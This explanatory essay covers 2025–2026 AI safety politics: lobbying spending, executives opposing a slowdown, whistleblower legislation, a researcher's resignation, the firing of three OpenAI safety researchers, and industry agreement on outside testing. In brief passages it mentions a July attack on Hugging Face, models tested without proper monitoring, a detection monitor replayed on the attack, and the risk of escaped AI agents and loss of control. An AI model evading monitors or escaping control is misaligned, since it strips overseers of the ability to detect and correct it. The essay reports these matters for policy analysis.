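Companies and their executives also funded election campaigns on opposing sides. The amounts below come from early filings, announcements and press reports, so they leave out most of what the groups raised during 2026.

| Group | Main backers | Amount | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in a personal capacity | $125 million raised in 2025 | One light national standard instead of state laws |
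| Meta's own groups | Meta | About $65 million planned for 2026 | State politicians friendly to AI |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Candidates who support AI safety rules |

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Legislators learn from attack adverts how supporting a bill might hurt them politically, but nothing about AI risk. Anthropic's money reduced that threat a little, though the first two amounts together are more than nine times its donation.

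### Nvidia and Cohere against coordination

Within three days in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft said that AI development should slow down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips they use, was the first major executive to oppose them. Infobae's *El jefe de Nvidia rechazó frenar la IA con Trump en altavoz* (2026) reports that President Trump called Huang while he was discussing the subject on stage in Los Angeles. Huang put him on loudspeaker, and the two agreed that they would not let a slowdown happen.

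Huang has a financial interest in opposing a slowdown, because a developer that waits longer between models buys its next chips later. Nvidia's shares fell about 3.4 percent that day. His position had hardened since August, when he said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He told CBS News that the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", though he added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe (The Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*).

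In models of opposed experts, an adviser biased against regulation can be useful to a legislator who also hears from the other side. But Huang offered a conclusion with little support that anyone could check. Trump had already made up his mind and said during the call that he had not known what Huang thought. Huang's dissent gave him a prominent ally against regulation.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to Taha in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but he disputed who should draft the rules, who should be allowed to take part and whose interests the rules would serve.

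Cohere would gain if its larger rivals could not coordinate, but it had also signed the EU code, so it was not opposing rules in general. Gomez's objection is useful to any official deciding whether to give the planned industry standards body an antitrust exemption. The official can find out how many seats smaller developers would have, what the tests would cost them, and whether members could agree to delay a product.

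### From a letter about silence to a whistleblower bill

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that, by May 2024, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had recently left OpenAI. One was Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on how to control very powerful AI. Leike complained that the team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. Outsiders could hardly have learned this small but concrete fact about a voluntary commitment any other way.

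OpenAI had also been asking departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Verge, they asked companies to drop such agreements, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, accept open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public.

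*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains the legal gap that the letter identified. US protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of specific kinds of lawbreaking, so an AI researcher who warns that a model is dangerous may be unprotected because no law has been broken. A lack of regulation therefore discourages warnings that might lead to regulation.

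| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 4, 2024 | The thirteen employees publish their letter |
| July 2024 | OpenAI whistleblowers complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission about restrictive agreements, and five senators write to the company |
| August 1, 2024 | Senator Chuck Grassley demands OpenAI's employment agreements |
| Early 2025 | Wiener proposes whistleblower protection in SB 53 |
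| May 15, 2025 | Grassley introduces the AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, with whistleblower protection |
| June 2026 | Grassley and Senator Chris Coons propose nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill |
| Late September 2026 | Grassley tries to pass his bill quickly by unanimous consent |
| November 5, 2026 | The bill is still pending |

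Senator Grassley's staff spoke to OpenAI employees twice in July 2024, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). His letter cited a report that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said it had already cancelled its non-disparagement terms.

Five senators wrote to OpenAI in July, reminding it of the promises it had made to the White House a year earlier and asking what it was doing to keep them, as NM Political Report's *Luján, others, request info on OpenAI allegations* describes. Although these voluntary commitments carried no penalty, they gave the senators a standard for questioning the company once its employees had said it was falling short.

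California's law, SB 53, came first. It began mainly as a whistleblower bill with a plan for public computing, and the safety framework duties came later. But SB 1047 had also included whistleblower protections, and its text predated the employees' open letter, so the employees strengthened the case for an idea Wiener already had.

Grassley's bill would protect more disclosures than SB 53 does. It covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, while SB 53 mostly requires the danger to be catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have had the broader standard for decades. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to override some state AI laws, co-sponsors the bill (Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)). The bill has support from both parties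 and would impose no new duties on how companies build models, but it has been pending for more than eighteen months.

### What followed Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In the thread reproduced in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, his new claim was that many executives and senior researchers make their public statements "sound sensible" but express fear in private. He did not reveal a hidden accident or a failed test.

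Outsiders can't easily check a claim about private fears, so confirmation from current employees mattered. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems follow human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for doing this with superintelligent systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but stressed that current models posed relatively little risk. On September 14 Bilal Chughtai, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, the third company on the list, gave a similar warning with few new facts.

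Members of Congress responded within a day. Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing his kill switch bill, and for people who already wanted a law, it probably was one more piece of evidence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators together behind one bill. But the talks soon stalled, and on September 16 Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

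The New York City Council did more in response to the warning. In late September its speaker, Julie Menin, presented a package of AI bills, and on September 28 the Council announced that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would testify under oath. Coxon appeared at Menin's request on October 5, four weeks after resigning. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Musk's AI company did not attend, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena.

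The council members heard from the companies and former insiders on the same day, so they could compare their answers. Coxon told them that nobody yet knew how to control any AI system. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the companies' representatives could not say how large the risk was. A company that can't estimate a risk is poorly placed to assure a legislator that its voluntary safeguards are enough.

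One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of any fines the city recovers. The Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar programme, which pays 10 to 30 percent of large penalties. The city's version would work only if there were rules for companies to break. Other bills would require outside validation of some systems before companies deploy them in the city and would let people harmed by AI sue developers. The resignation had led to sworn testimony, but the bills were still proposals at the time of the hearing.

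Kokotajlo also testified to the Council and, on September 30, to a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate their whole research process by the end of 2028. He had left OpenAI more than two years earlier. A former employee can keep explaining the industry to legislators long after news coverage ends, although their knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly.

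### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in public. It denied firing them for raising concerns. OpenAI did not specify the information in its full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

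Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. Constantin also reports that OpenAI had allowed Redwood and the evaluation organisation METR to examine internal records of the July attack on Hugging Face.

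The researchers gave a different account. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that managers told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with the group. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason for the firing a pretext (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In their joint letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang had also told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

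Nobody outside the company can tell from the public evidence which account is true. Both could be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less outspoken employees. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor what models are thinking, and let staff talk openly with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. Signing contracts with auditors who can publish criticism would be better evidence that it did.

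Other OpenAI employees provided the most useful new fact for legislators, and Representative Greg Casar's letters show how he used it. On August 10, he led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents. OpenAI replied on August 31. Two days later, Casar called the answer insufficient, partly because the company had not released the logs he wanted (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

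On October 29 Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI again. By then they knew from a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned any of this, so staff dissent had let legislators find an important omission in the company's official answer. The employees' complaint looks well founded, because OpenAI reported the same day that its new monitors, run on a replay of the attack, raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead.

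The letter asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight existed. It set a November 13 deadline for answers to eleven sets of questions. Its signers were in the minority and could not compel a reply, but that changes in January, when Democrats take over the committees. Lau and colleagues report that Senator Ed Markey has already joked that they will need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

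### Outsiders against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

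The best-known signers were university academics from outside the company, such as the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They could judge Anthropic's published policies but had no special knowledge of its models, and the statement gave officials little that they could not have read in the company's own announcements. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, which may make it harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint. Still, regulators gained mainly attention from the statement, and it should not be counted as staff dissent.

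### How disagreement can work against regulation

Legislators may take a public split among AI companies as proof that the science is unsettled and that they should wait. Huang called the prediction that AI could destroy humanity unscientific, and Trump called it a hoax, while several of Nvidia's largest customers said the opposite. A senator who did not want to vote could cite either side. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that members of Congress were already divided within their own parties. The companies' disagreement therefore can't be the only cause of delay.

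One reply to the argument for waiting to regulate is that many rules make sense without agreement on the risk of extinction. A duty to report an escaped AI agent is reasonable whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 20 percent, and the reports would help narrow the disagreement. The argument for waiting is stronger against costly measures, such as a halt to development, whose benefits depend heavily on the size of the risk.

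Advocates of regulation also disagree with one another. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) described a feud between those worried about future catastrophe and those worried about present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. People focused on present harms called the talk of catastrophe hype, or a trick by tech companies to distract the public, and many of those worried about catastrophe dismissed present harms as trivial by comparison. Arnold and Toner argued that the feud was helping to "clear the field for tech lobbyists". The division was still visible at the New York hearing in October 2026, where EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, urged the Council to deal with the harms already affecting New Yorkers.

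Arnold and Toner proposed that the two camps push for measures both could support, such as outside audits, incident tracking and clear liability rules. Menin's package includes some measures of this kind. Its right to sue could help people harmed by today's AI systems, and outside validation could catch more dangerous systems later. The two camps could support a joint bill while still disagreeing over priorities.

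A more worrying possibility is that companies will respond to dissent by becoming more secretive. Wang warned that the lesson for remaining staff was that they could be fired next "without being told why". Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of self-policing. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California regulators receive some incident reports under SB 53, but those are confidential.

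Governments can also punish openness. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to capture its regulators, after one of its founders published an essay about the risks of AI. A company considering whether to break with its competitors may reasonably conclude that it is safer to stay quiet.

Current proposals for whistleblower law, the usual answer to retaliation, might not have protected the three researchers. Grassley's bill mainly covers reports to government and complaints inside the company, whereas OpenAI reportedly objected to their contact with an outside research group. If outside evaluators are to do much of the checking, the law will need to define what employees may tell them. The researchers asked OpenAI to define this itself, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

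Finally, a dramatic warning can lead to hasty rules. The Council held its hearing within two weeks of Menin presenting the bills, some of which would impose one city's requirements on systems used worldwide. Coxon himself told members that a kill switch might help in the short term but would probably not be enough. Congress, though, has hardly rushed. The Whistleblower Protection Act for AI is a modest bill that addresses a specific complaint, which legislators have had two years to examine.

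### When rivals agreed on outside testing

In July 2026, competitors found rare agreement on the chief executives' proposals for outside testing. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing.

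Many of the companies' employees also agreed with one another. In July, senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that society might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, but that competition made it hard for one company to slow down alone (Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*). Wang later counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of staff at frontier developers. The signers included both people whom critics would call dissenters and the executives they worked for.

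These positions do not fit easily into a simple choice between a united front and open dissent. The companies were asking for outside tests that could become compulsory, which they should not have done if unity always removed the demand for law. Coxon, the most prominent dissenter of the year, wanted more unity, in the form of an agreement among US companies to slow down together. Huang and Gomez disagreed with the leading developers in ways that could delay or narrow regulation.

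The timing suggests that government pressure helped produce the agreement. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published a draft law with outside audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Amodei made his proposal for compulsory testing in response to Trump's order that month, and Hassabis published his in July. Companies that expect some regulation have good reason to agree on a version they can accept.

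The agreement still helped legislators. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on July 21, a week after Hassabis's proposal, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a testing framework for frontier models. The bill came too soon for the proposal to have been its main cause, but the largest developers' offer to test models before release made it difficult to argue that such testing was unworkable.

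Unity of this kind also has dangers. Axios notes that large developers already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups would struggle. The leading companies could also unite behind tests they know they can pass and treat anything stricter as unreasonable. Some of their leaders' spending also conflicted with their proposals, since Brockman was funding a campaign for light regulation while Altman was calling for outside certification.

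Legislators therefore need dissent from companies to learn what a jointly supported rule would cost smaller competitors, and dissent from staff to learn whether the tests are any good. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were among the people best placed to tell them whether outside evaluators at OpenAI could see what they needed.
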